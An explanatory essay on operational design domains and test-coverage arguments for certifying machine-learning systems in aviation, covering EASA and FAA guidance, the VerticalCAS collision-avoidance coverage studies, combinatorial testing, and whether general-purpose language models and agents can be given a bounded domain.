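Several other objectives keep the evidence specific to one model and one task. EASA will not accept applications that keep learning in operation, so the manufacturer has to confirm that the system cannot. Anyone who reuses a trained model has to assess whether the new task and ODD are compatible with the old ones. A manufacturer that buys a complex model but needs only some of its functions should deactivate the rest. This seems feasible for a separate output of a vision system but much harder for a language model, whose abilities share the same weights.

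### From guidance to rules

EASA has since begun to turn its guidance into regulation. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that should maintain the current level of safety. Matt Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that it sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and that a second proposal will apply them to particular areas of aviation. The comment period closed in March 2026, but as of September EASA had not published its responses. The 2024 objectives on coverage are therefore still guidance.

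In June 2026 EASA also released a draft of its next concept paper, Issue 03, for comment by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the draft extends the framework to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards; symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules or knowledge; and advanced automation in which the human user may not be present.

EASA still ties AI assurance to the operating domain. Its September 2026 paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific defines AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its function safely and reliably within its "declared operational domain" (EASA, 2026). The paper suggests that regulators ask where the domain ends, whether the data is representative, and whether the tests include abnormal conditions and edge cases, but it doesn't prescribe a way to measure coverage. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework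 for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that EASA leaves the choice of tools and processes open, and proposes deriving the model's ODD step by step from a description of how the whole system will operate.

An industry committee run jointly by SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE is writing a standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, that both European and American regulators might accept, much as they accept DO-178C for conventional software. According to the committee's August 2025 slides (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025), the first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment. It will apply to aircraft, with or without a crew, and to air traffic systems, but only up to assurance level C, so manufacturers cannot use it when the safety assessment calls for level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report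 that the committee has not agreed on guidance for those levels.

The committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026, after working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot, but missed that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A companion report on how reinforcement learning would fit into the standard is due in mid-2027.

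### The FAA's list and the Collins adviser

The FAA has started from individual products instead. Its AI roadmap favours using existing certification processes wherever they work and starting gradually with less critical functions. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on research conducted between 2021 and 2024, expresses less confidence in existing processes and recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI.

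Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for manufacturers, report that the FAA is concerned that ED-324 concentrates on how developers build a model and not enough on the model they deploy. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that determine whether a trained model can reliably meet its requirements:

- Precision: how closely the model's outputs match the expected outputs in the data.
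- Behaviour: what the model does inside its ODD, which counts as intended behaviour, and outside it, which counts as unintended behaviour.
- Expected error: a statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions.
- Level of confidence: a statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is.
- Sensitivity: how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.
- Data completeness: whether the data used to build the model covers the domain of valid input values.

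Applicants would have to set requirements for each of these and show that the deployed system meets them. Data completeness is only one item, and it concerns the range of valid inputs. It would not reveal that the model is inaccurate in part of that range, which the measures of precision and error cover. The definition of behaviour also makes the boundary of the ODD very important. A bad answer inside the domain is an error, and the applicant has to keep such errors within agreed limits. Anything the model does outside the domain is unintended, even if the answer is right.

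The Recommended Cruise Level function from Collins Aerospace is an example of this approach. It suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot, using a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its ODD, and its training data and process, along with test results showing that the model met its requirements. Collins and the FAA agreed on how this kind of evidence could satisfy existing regulations, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper.

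The issue paper approves only a method of showing compliance, not the safety of the network on any aircraft. Collins also deliberately chose an easy case. The function only advises the pilot, who makes the decision, so it is at level D, for which DO-178C requires no code coverage even in ordinary software. The case shows that a regulator will accept an argument based on an ODD and test data when a failure would do little harm. It provides almost no evidence about whether the same argument would be enough for a system that lands the aircraft.

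### What makes these domains workable

The cruise-level adviser also shows why an ODD can work well in aviation. It has a fixed function, which is to recommend an altitude. Because it replaces an existing algorithm, engineers can presumably run that algorithm on any test input and compare the answers. This gives them a good oracle, or way to check whether an output is correct, which many machine learning systems lack. EASA similarly lets manufacturers test "surrogate models", networks that imitate a more computationally demanding calculation, entirely on data from a high-fidelity model.

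The conditions are also measurable. An aircraft's instruments already record its weight, altitude and outside temperature. Engineers can define the domain as ranges of these values, divide the ranges into intervals to check which ones the data covers, and program the system to withhold its advice when a value is out of range.

Physics and the aircraft's certified limits restrict those numbers too. An airliner has a maximum weight and altitude, and a passenger's request can't raise either. The list of conditions can therefore be meaningfully complete, at least for the parameters on it. Roads have fewer firm limits, which is partly why robotaxi companies choose particular streets and map them in advance.

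Finally, the model is frozen. It doesn't learn after the engineers test it, so their results apply to the network that flies. The results can still become outdated if conditions change, for example if an airline starts flying to airports that are much hotter or higher than those in the data.

All of this makes three of the four conditions of a coverage argument much easier to meet, though it does not guarantee the remaining one, that the model behaves uniformly within each interval. The advantages shrink when a system uses a camera. Its function may still be fixed and its weights frozen, but its input is a grid of pixels, and no instrument records whether the background of an image is unusual.

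### The domain to which the model responds

Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024), question whether the domain that engineers write down is the one that matters for the model. People describe a road by its layout, signs, weather and other users, but a neural network receives arrays of numbers and may group them in completely different ways. ODDs list fog and rain because they make driving harder for people, although they may not be what causes the network's errors. The paper gives the example of YOLO v5, an image recognition model that identified street art on the side of a building as a bus. An ordinary ODD would not mark that building as a difficult case.

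This is a reason to doubt the uniformity assumption in a coverage argument. "City street, dry, daylight" may be a single cell in the engineers' table, but it can contain both an easy scene and a painted wall that the model consistently gets wrong. Ryan and McDermid argue that defining the ODD more tightly, testing more edge cases and collecting more data will at best "plug a few more holes", and may give engineers false confidence.

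They also point to a 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The system kept changing its classification of her, lost track of her path each time, and failed to warn the distracted safety driver. This example supports their argument only in part. US accident investigators found that the system's designers had not provided for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, so the human description of the domain also had a gap, which a better list might have exposed.

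Ryan and McDermid would still begin the design with a human description of the domain. Engineers would then probe the trained model to find out where it works, describe the gaps in terms safety engineers can use, and decide how to handle each one. They might add a monitor that recognizes the troublesome inputs, or change the wider system so that a mistake does no harm. They would retrain the model only if a gap posed a severe risk and they had no better way to handle it.

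Theirs is a position paper with no experiments, and they say they don't know how feasible the approach is. The translation step looks especially difficult because a region of the input space that the model handles badly may not correspond to anything people have a word for. The monitor would also need a rule for brief exits, since a camera system might leave its real domain for a single frame and return in the next. Retraining may close one gap and open others, and engineers would then have to map the model's domain again and revise the parts of the safety case that relied on the old map.

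## Counting how much of an operating domain has been tested

EASA asks manufacturers to show that their test data covers the whole ODD, but it doesn't say how to calculate the coverage. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) offer a procedure that calculates coverage as a single percentage. They try it on VerticalCAS, a research system that helps an aircraft avoid a collision by changing altitude. It takes five values describing the encounter with another aircraft, the "intruder", and gives the pilot an advisory such as "do not descend" or "climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more".

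### From 55 million cells to 76,416

Engineers begin by grouping parameters that describe similar conditions. The type and intensity of precipitation, for example, might become one parameter. Grouping shortens the list but can mask safety-critical behaviour, so engineers should check for this. VerticalCAS has so few inputs that Stefani and colleagues skip this step.

Next, engineers work out how the parameters depend on each other. Some dependencies follow from physics, and engineers have to estimate others from data. These estimates can show that a combination is rare, but that combination stays on the list if the regulator wants every combination tested.

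Engineers then remove the combinations that can't occur or can't lead to harm. For VerticalCAS, Stefani and colleagues use two rules. The first removes encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart in altitude to come within 100 feet of each other vertically. The maximum vertical speed is 3,200 feet a minute, or about 53 feet a second, so if the intruder flies level and the aircraft will be closest in τ seconds, they can get that close only if their altitudes now differ by at most about 100 + 53τ feet. With ten seconds left, that limit is about 630 feet. The second rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

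Finally, engineers divide each parameter's range into intervals, which turns the domain into a grid of cells. They then count the cells that contain at least one data point.

| Input | Range | Intervals in the full grid | Intervals in the reduced grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
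| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | Nine options | 9 | 1 |

The full grid has 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 cells. Treating the intruder's vertical speed and the previous advisory as single values cuts this to 192,000, and applying the two rules cuts it to 76,416. Stefani and colleagues had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, which covered 2,001 of the remaining cells, or 2.62%. They expected a low figure because those simulations were not designed to cover the domain. The procedure also lists the cells with no data, which engineers can turn into new simulations.

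The largest cut in the number of cells, by a factor of 288, came from choosing to leave out two inputs, the intruder's vertical speed and the previous advisory. Real intruders climb and descend, but in these simulations they all flew level. Stefani and colleagues leave out the previous advisory because it keeps the advice consistent from one second to the next and doesn't describe the positions of the aircraft. If they had kept both inputs, the same data could have covered at most about 0.1% of the 55 million cells.

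Removing the previous advisory may hide gaps in testing. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained nine separate networks for VerticalCAS, one for each previous advisory. In such a system, a cell could count as covered even if eight of the nine networks had never received an input from it.

The two rules are better justified, but the second also assumes that the network will leave two aircraft alone if they are moving apart. If one is 200 feet below the other and descending, a mistaken order to climb could create the danger that the system is supposed to prevent. The second rule alone removes about half of the 192,000 cells. The data had reached 6,455 cells before the two rules were applied, and the rules removed more than two-thirds of those.

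A cell counts as covered whether or not the advisory was right. Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety, and compare it to the first of Voas's conditions, that a test must reach a fault to reveal it. They also point out that the grid describes the network's inputs, but the network may represent two neighbouring inputs very differently.

How much of a domain the data fills can also be measured without a grid. Stefani and colleagues discuss a 2024 comparison of several geometric methods by Hirschle and colleagues. One is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the data points. It gives a clear outer boundary but counts holes in the data as covered, such as the empty middle of a ring of points. Another method draws a ball around each point and adds up the volumes. The result depends heavily on the radius, and because the balls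 can overlap, coverage can exceed 100%. Hirschle and colleagues preferred kernel density estimation, which smooths the points to estimate how densely the data fills each region and so shows where data is sparse.

### Comparing the data with a target distribution

A dataset can cover nearly every interval and still contain far too few examples of the conditions the system will usually meet. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani et al., August 2026) addresses this lack of representativeness by having engineers choose a target distribution for each parameter and then measure how far the test data departs from it. The target should preferably come from real operations, but engineers without such data can use simulations, a physical argument or expert judgement.

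One of the paper's measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P(x) is the share of data that the target puts in interval x, and Q(x) is the share actually there, the divergence is

D = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. Suppose the target is an equal split between climbing and descending, but 90% of the test data comes from climbs. The divergence is then 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51, using natural logarithms. The paper treats 0.50 or more as a failure, though it presents its thresholds as engineering guidance, not regulatory limits.

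An empty interval would make the divergence infinite, so the paper assigns each empty interval a millionth of the data. An interval that should hold 1% of the data but holds none then adds about 0.09 to the total. With a billionth instead, the same interval would add about 0.16.

EASA suggests the chi-squared test, a standard way to check whether data fits a distribution. The paper tried it, and it rejected every parameter, even time to closest approach, which matched its target almost perfectly. For a given mismatch, the test's statistic grows in proportion to the number of data points. If the target is an even split and the data splits 50.2% to 49.8%, the statistic is 0.16 for 10,000 points, far below the usual cutoff of 3.84. For 1.97 million points it is about 32, and the test firmly rejects the data. The test also assumes that data points are independent, but rows recorded moments apart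 in the same simulated encounter are not.

The paper therefore adds a second measure, Cramér's V, which removes the effect of sample size by dividing the chi-squared statistic by the number of points and taking the square root. The two measures give opposite results for relative altitude. The data reached 89.65% of the altitude intervals, but most of it was within 500 feet of zero, while the target was much broader. The divergence was 1.04, a clear failure, but V was 0.17, which the paper rates as good.

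However, the published values of V look too low. The paper reports 0.0013 for time to closest approach, which by its formula implies a chi-squared statistic of about 3, but with 100 intervals the test rejects only above about 123. The figures would make sense if the calculation had also divided by the number of intervals. In that case, altitude should have scored about 1.7 and failed on both measures.

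The verdict also depends on the target distribution. Experts had assumed that altitude differences would follow a broad normal distribution, but the paper acknowledges that realistic encounters cluster near small differences. The data may therefore have failed partly because the target was wrong.

Checking one parameter at a time can also miss serious gaps. Suppose that in half of the test encounters the aircraft is below the intruder and descending, and in the other half it is above and climbing. Altitude and vertical speed each split evenly between positive and negative, as the target requires, so both pass. But the data contains no encounters in which the aircraft converge. The paper leaves the joint distribution of the parameters out of its scope.

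When each input is counted separately, the VerticalCAS data covers 100% of the intervals for time, 90% for altitude and 64% for the aircraft's own vertical speed. The April paper combined the same three inputs and found data in only 3.36% of the 192,000 cells. The two papers use somewhat different ranges and intervals, but that can't explain much of the gap.

### Combinatorial coverage

EASA's requirement to cover all pairs of ODD parameters falls between checking single parameters and filling every cell. Software testers call this combinatorial testing, which covers every combination of a few parameters at a time. A system with 20 parameters, each with five possible values, has 5²⁰ full combinations, or about 95 trillion. But it has only 190 pairs of parameters, each with 25 combinations of values, which makes 4,750 value pairs to cover. One test covers 190 of these, so in theory 25 tests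 could cover them all. Real test sets need more because some pairs inevitably repeat. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, suggest allowing two to three times the theoretical minimum, which here means 50 to 75 tests.

The same idea works for triples and larger groups. A dataset's t-way coverage is the number of valid combinations of t values that appear in it, divided by the number that could appear. In this example, the list of combinations grows to 142,500 for triples and about 606 million for groups of six.

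Machine learning engineers often want to compare two datasets with each other instead of comparing one with every possible combination. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced a measure of the share of combinations in one dataset, such as the test data, that never appear in another, such as the training data. A score of 0 means the training data contains every combination in the test data, and a score of 1 means it contains none of them.

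Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, tried the measure on images of handwritten digits, training a network on upright digits and testing it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether its shape contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and which of 25 regions it falls in on a map produced by another neural network. They counted a rotated image as covered if every pair of its factor values appeared together in at least one upright image.

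| Rotation | Images covered | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 98% | 96% | 81% |
| 45° | 83% | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 68% | 21% | 9% |

Uncovered images were harder at every angle, so the measure is useful for finding difficult tests, but it is much less useful as reassurance. At 90°, more than two-thirds of the images contained only familiar pairs, and the network still got four out of five of those wrong. The result also depended on the choice of factors. When Cody and colleagues left out the map regions in early experiments, coverage no longer correlated with error, because the other factors hardly change when an image rotates.

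### How many factors it takes to cause a failure

If no fault needs more than t particular values to trigger it, combinatorial tests that cover all t-way combinations will trigger every fault. To find evidence of how large t needs to be, Kuhn and colleagues counted the conditions required to reproduce each failure. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is high and the timer is set to 20 minutes, the count is two.

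Kuhn and colleagues drew on several collections of failures. Of 342 recalls of medical devices with software faults, 109 had enough detail to analyse. Testing all pairs of settings would have revealed 97% of these faults, and none needed more than four conditions to trigger it. For the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions explained more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six. Kuhn and colleagues added 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and found a similar pattern. Testing all pairs was less effective on the planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, where it found over 80% of some kinds of bugs but only about half of those in the planning engine and its interfaces.

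NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* summarizes this work as the "interaction rule": all or nearly all failures involve between one and six factors. NIST calls testing up to that level "effectively exhaustive", but notes that it can't guarantee finding every defect. Kuhn and colleagues also caution that nobody can know in advance how many factors must combine to trigger the faults in a new system. Continuous inputs have to be divided into intervals, which brings back the uniformity assumption, and the method may work less well when a failure depends on the order of events.

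Another reason for caution is that all of these figures come from failures that somebody noticed and explained. A fault that needs ten particular conditions will rarely occur, and engineers may struggle to reproduce it when it does, so it is less likely to end up in the data.

The rule plausibly holds for ordinary software because most decisions in code involve only one or two conditions, as they did in the satellite software that Dupuy and Leveson tested. A neural network has no such limit, since each output can depend a little on every input. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (2018) suggested that the rule might also apply to neural networks, but tested only two-way combinations and left larger ones to future work.

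In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) gave four models 1,500 questions about images, then degraded the images and the wording. They made five kinds of change to the images, such as blur, and five to the text, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. They tested all 40 single changes and all 400 combinations of one image change with one text change. In one example, a model correctly answered "black" when either the image was slightly blurred or the question had a few garbled characters, but answered "brown" when both changes were made.

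Wan and Wang then looked at the questions that a model had answered correctly in the original form and under all 40 single changes. The two strongest models, both from the Qwen family, failed between 26% and 29% of these questions under at least one combination of changes. About 90% of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang ran them again, so most weren't due to random variation.

They also checked how many of the affected questions a smaller set of tests would have found. They described each combination of an image change and a text change by four factors, the kind and strength of each change. It takes at least 25 tests to cover every pair of values. On average, such sets found 53% of the affected questions for one Qwen model and 57% for the other, so full pairwise coverage missed nearly half. Choosing 25 tests at random found about 43%, and starting with the strongest changes found 65%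 to 68%. Starting with the combinations that had caused the most trouble for other models found about 80%.

The number of factors in a failure also depends on how testers describe it. They could treat "slightly blurred image" as one value of a single factor and "lightly garbled text" as one value of another. Each failure would then involve just two factors and the interaction rule would hold, but covering all the pairs would take all 400 tests. The rule saves effort only if testers choose factors that match how the model fails, and for a learned model they have little to guide that choice.

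In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) report a more encouraging result about average performance. They studied four image classifiers and one text classifier. Three kinds of change at six levels each, including no change, give 216 combinations. They tested those with at most two changes at once and trained a simple statistical model to predict accuracy on the other 125. If the changes acted independently, a classifier that scored 90%, 80% and 70% under three separate changes would score about 50% under all three, the product of those scores. The statistical model can also learn from pairs of changes whose effects don't multiply this way. Its estimates of average accuracy over groups of three- and four-way combinations were less than 7% off overall, though the error reached about 11 percentage points where all three changes were severe.

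Both results can be true because they concern different claims. On the questions that the Qwen models had passed in every single-change test, the models failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests. Average accuracy was therefore above 99%, and tests of one or two changes might well have predicted that. But the failures were spread over more than a quarter of the questions. Low-order combinations can therefore give some support to a safety case that depends on average accuracy, but they aren't enough for one that requires the model to answer every question correctly under every combination of changes. Arif and colleagues warn that their predictions may fail when three or more changes interact in ways that pairs don't reveal, and suggest running some higher-order tests as well.

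Wan and Wang's models are small by current standards, with at most eight billion parameters, and more capable models might fail less often. Still, their results refute any general rule that pairwise coverage finds nearly all of a learned model's failures.

### When covering every cell amounts to a proof

A grid of passing tests can support a claim about every input if something limits how much the system can change between tests. Mathematicians call this limit a Lipschitz constant. Let m(x) be a safety margin for the input x. It is positive when the output is acceptable, and larger when the output is further from being unacceptable. Suppose that the margin changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs, and that every input x lies within a distance ε of some test t. Then

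m(x) ≥ m(t) − Lε

If every test passes with a margin above Lε, the margin is positive for every input in the domain. The limit on how quickly the margin can change between inputs replaces the uniformity assumption.

Suppose a network has five inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. Engineers divide each input into ten equal intervals, which gives 10⁵ cells, and run one test at the centre of each cell. If they measure distance by the largest difference in any one input, no point in a cell is more than 0.05 from its centre. With L = 4, the margin can fall by at most 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 between the centre and any other point in the cell. If the lowest margin in any test is 0.25, the margin is at least 0.05 everywhere, which proves the claim.

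Suppose one test passes with a margin of only 0.15. The margin might drop to −0.05 elsewhere in the cell. The engineers can halve the cell in every direction, which creates 32 smaller cells, and test the centre of each. Within each smaller cell the margin can fall by only 0.1, so a margin of 0.15 at every centre would be enough.

The argument needs a proven value of L. The steepest change seen in testing isn't enough, because there could be a steeper one between the tested inputs. For a typical network, engineers can calculate an upper limit on L by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. This limit is valid but often very loose. If a network has six layers of weights and each can stretch distances by a factor of three, the limit is 3⁶ = 729. The tests in the example would then need margins above 36.

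The argument is also difficult to apply wherever the right answer changes. If an aircraft should climb on one side of a line and descend on the other, a network with smoothly varying scores must score the two options equally at some point. The margin there is zero, so no grid is fine enough. The argument can work only if the specification allows either answer in a narrow band around the line.

Julian and Kochenderfer took a related approach with VerticalCAS. They used verification tools that calculate limits on the network's output over a whole region of inputs, instead of testing one point in a cell and limiting the change around it. For each region, they considered every advisory the network might give and every way the aircraft might respond within set limits on its acceleration. They followed all the possible results forward in time and found that none led to a near mid-air collision.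 The system is therefore safe for every encounter within those assumptions, including encounters that no simulation has tried.

The analysis covered intruders in level flight, and when Julian and Kochenderfer relaxed the limits on how the aircraft could move, they found encounters that might be unsafe. Their networks were also tiny, with three inputs and five hidden layers of 25 units each. But the verification tools could establish correctness throughout a cell without running a separate test for every encounter. In the coverage count for the same kind of system, millions of rows of data reached under 3% of the cells, and even 100% coverage would not have shown that the advice was right throughout any of them.

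### Growth with the number of inputs

The size of the grid soon becomes a problem, whether engineers test the cells or analyse them. With ten intervals per input, each new input multiplies the number of cells by ten. The number of value pairs grows much more slowly.

| Inputs | Cells | Value pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10⁵ | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 4,500 |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 19,000 |
| 50 | 10⁵⁰ | 122,500 |

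A computer running a billion tests a second would finish the five-input grid in a ten-thousandth of a second, but the 50-input grid would take about 3 × 10³³ years. A few hundred tests would probably still cover all 122,500 pairs in the larger grid, but would reach only a few in every 10⁴⁸ cells. Testers could therefore truthfully report 100% pairwise coverage with almost the entire grid untested.

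Removing impossible combinations only partly offsets the growth in cells as inputs are added. The two rules for VerticalCAS removed 60% of the cells, but one more input with ten intervals would multiply the remaining cells by ten. Even if similar rules eliminated all but one cell in a trillion from the 50-input grid, 10³⁸ would remain. More inputs also make the bounded-change argument harder when distance is measured in a straight line. The distance from the centre of a cell to its corner is about 0.11 with five inputs and 0.35 with 50, so the tests need margins about three times as large for the same L.

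Images have far more than 50 inputs. The small digit pictures that Cody and colleagues used have 784 pixels each, so dividing brightness into ten levels would give 10⁷⁸⁴ cells. Covering them all would be impossible, and there would be no point, because most contain static-like patterns that no camera would produce. *Input Distribution Coverage* tries to avoid those patterns by training a second neural network to describe realistic images with a much shorter list of numbers, then measuring combinatorial coverage over that list.

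This can make the count manageable, but the list now comes from a learned model. A kind of image that was missing from the model's training data may not fit properly on the list, and testing everything on the list wouldn't reveal the gap. To turn such coverage into a proof, engineers would have to show that every image the system will receive is close to one that the second network can represent, and limit how much the system's output can change between the two.

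## Whether a general-purpose model can have an operating domain

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A prompt of 1,000 tokens is roughly a page and a half of English, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ such prompts. Nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of them, and many models accept prompts hundreds of times longer.

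The number of possible prompts does not by itself rule out an operating domain for a language model. A million-pixel photograph has far more possible versions, yet aviation engineers still write an operational design domain (ODD) for a camera that looks for runways. They describe each landing by its altitude, light and weather, and count combinations of those conditions instead of possible images. A language model would need some equivalent way to describe prompts.

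### What text lacks

It is hard to write an operational design domain (ODD) table for prompts because there is no agreed set of attributes like the one ISO 34503 provides for roads. Language and length are easy to specify. Subject, tone and purpose also seem relevant, but two testers would divide them differently. Even for driving, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* argues that nobody can enumerate every situation and that tree-like lists are too simple, because an ODD also has to record how things relate to each other. Prompts are even harder to enumerate than road situations because they can be about anything people write about, while a road has a limited range of things on it.

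The prompt may also omit the fact that determines whether an answer is acceptable. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a request to rewrite a passage, which could come in identical words from a non-native speaker improving their own work or a student disguising someone else's. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) tests models by including a user profile with each request. The model should refuse only if the answer would be dangerous for that person. For example, a marathon training plan is fine for most people but not for someone with a serious heart condition. In ordinary use, the model often has no such profile.

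Text has no physical limits. The main hard limit on a prompt is its length, which the developer sets. A developer can declare legal questions outside the domain, but no instrument measures whether a message is a legal question. For example, "My landlord has changed the locks, what should I write to him?" is a request for both legal advice and help with a letter. The range of subjects also keeps growing as people ask about events and products that didn't exist when the testers made their list.

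Finally, no measure of distance between prompts guarantees that a small change is harmless. If someone asks which of five mushrooms are safe to eat, adding the word "not" should reverse the answer, while translating the question into Welsh changes nearly every token and should leave the answer the same. The bounded-change argument, which turned a grid of passing tests into a proof, depends on a limit on how much can change between neighbouring inputs, and counting changed words doesn't provide one. Researchers can instead measure distance inside the model, but they then have to show that prompts the model represents similarly call for similar answers.

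### Tools and long tasks

Many models now work as agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes systems that plan, look things up, use tools and adapt over time. An agent that picks one of 20 tools at each of 30 steps can follow 20³⁰, or about 10³⁹, different sequences, not counting differences in what it sends to each tool or what comes back. Some of what comes back is text from web pages and files written by people with no connection to the user. Each step also depends on the one before, so a new version of the model can reach situations the old version never did, even if its users make the same requests.

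Engineers can still write part of an operational design domain (ODD) for an agent. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose an ODD with five dimensions: the physical surroundings, what the sensors can perceive, context such as the time of day, who has authority over what, and social rules such as privacy. They add limits on the agent's autonomy, the tools it may use and how long it can run before a checkpoint. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit three rooms and bring water if needed. The system blocks the visit to one room because a clinical procedure is under way there, and lets the robot use a dim corridor at reduced speed.

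This domain mostly describes the care home and its rules. A separate layer checks whether the robot's plan matches the caregiver's request and complies with policy. Bensalem and colleagues list the translation of informal intentions and policies into checkable rules as an open problem. They also hold that the failures of such agents are "open-ended and cannot be enumerated at design time". Their paper is a position paper, and they have not tested the architecture as a whole.

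### A separate domain for each use

Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that evaluating the safety of a general model is intractable without an operating domain, because the model has so many possible applications. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than certify a "generic" vehicle for every purpose. On this view, whoever wants to deploy a general model should carry out a separate risk assessment for each intended use, and nobody needs to evaluate the model on every conceivable task first.

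Khlaaf proposes an ODD with five categories:

- The application, from a list of 17 such as human health, law and finance.
- The people involved, including users, data owners and anyone who oversees the system.
- The "vector", or the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as the training data or the interface.
- Protected characteristics, such as age, race and disability.
- Assets, such as data, money and computing power.

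Assessors look for hazards in each category and record each hazard's severity, likelihood and a way to reduce it. One sample entry concerns a skin cancer classifier whose training data doesn't properly represent some groups. The application is human health, the vector is training data and the protected characteristic is race. The harm is that the classifier could miss cancers on non-white skin. Khlaaf rates the hazard as critical and probable.

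Counting only the main entries under each heading, the scheme has 17 × 8 × 6 × 19 × 7, or about 108,500, combinations. Choosing one application leaves 6,384, many of them irrelevant, so a team could plausibly work through them all. But each combination is a place to look for hazards and can contain very different prompts. For example, a pensioner's question about hay fever and one about an overdose both involve human health, an end user and age. Full coverage would show that the assessors had considered every heading, which is useful evidence for a hazard analysis, but not that the model answered either question well. Khlaaf leaves the estimation of likelihoods to future work.

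A model that anyone can use for anything has no defined set of intended uses to assess, so under the proposal nobody could justify a general claim that it is safe. This seems to me a strength if safety cases are meant to limit what companies can claim, but it gives a developer little help in deciding whether to release the model.

### Small domains and simple guards

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can assure the behaviour of a large machine learning model to the standard that critical systems need. They would build simpler systems around the model to limit the damage when it fails. For example, if a model recommends actions, a conventional program called a guard could check each action and block the dangerous ones.

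A guard can have a much smaller domain than the system it protects. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of automatic emergency braking, which uses a simple sensor such as radar and a model of how the car moves. Its domain might be "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph", which they call a micro-ODD. The conditions are few and measurable, so engineers can give strong assurance for the emergency braking without knowing where the car's main AI works well. A car could have several guards, each for a different micro-ODD, and a selector that switches between them.

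Simple guards can be crude. Emergency braking, for example, may stop the car for no good reason and cause a rear-end collision. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest adding another layer that uses AI between the main system and the emergency brakes. If the main system recognizes a cardboard box and plans to drive over it, the middle layer might see only an unidentified obstacle and change lanes before the emergency system has to brake. Engineers need to show only that this layer makes emergency stops less frequent, because the emergency brakes provide the safety.

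The same idea works for a language model when its text leads to an action with a few measurable values, such as a payment. It works much less well when the text itself is harmful. A guard against bad medical advice has to understand the advice and know something about the patient, so it probably needs its own AI. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that general rules built into guards, such as ethical principles, cannot give assurance, because a guard needs an accurate picture of the situation to apply them. They also distrust safeguards inside the model, which may share its mistakes. They want developers to provide interfaces that let companies attach external guards once those companies know how the model will be used.

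They are pessimistic partly because they believe that language models have no explicit model of the world and work by statistical association. That description is contentious, and the abilities of current models make it harder to defend. But the case for external guards requires only the more modest premise that nobody can reliably predict when the model will fail.

### Context and capability

The BIG argument, by Habli and colleagues at the University of York, places a model's safety case inside a larger safety case for the system that uses it. The larger case has to argue that the system is safe both within and outside its defined operating context. Engineers identify hazards in that context, turn them into safety requirements and pass the relevant ones down to the model, so the model's case can refer to specific requirements drawn from a defined context.

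One example from Habli and colleagues is an AI system that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Sudden changes in dose can cause serious harm. For the same patients, clinicians made large dose changes in 3% of cases, while the original model recommended them in 35%. Habli and colleagues retrained the model with a penalty for changes above a set amount, which reduced its figure to 8%. The clinical setting provided the quantity to measure, the threshold and a standard of comparison, all of which a general-purpose model lacks until someone chooses a specific use for it.

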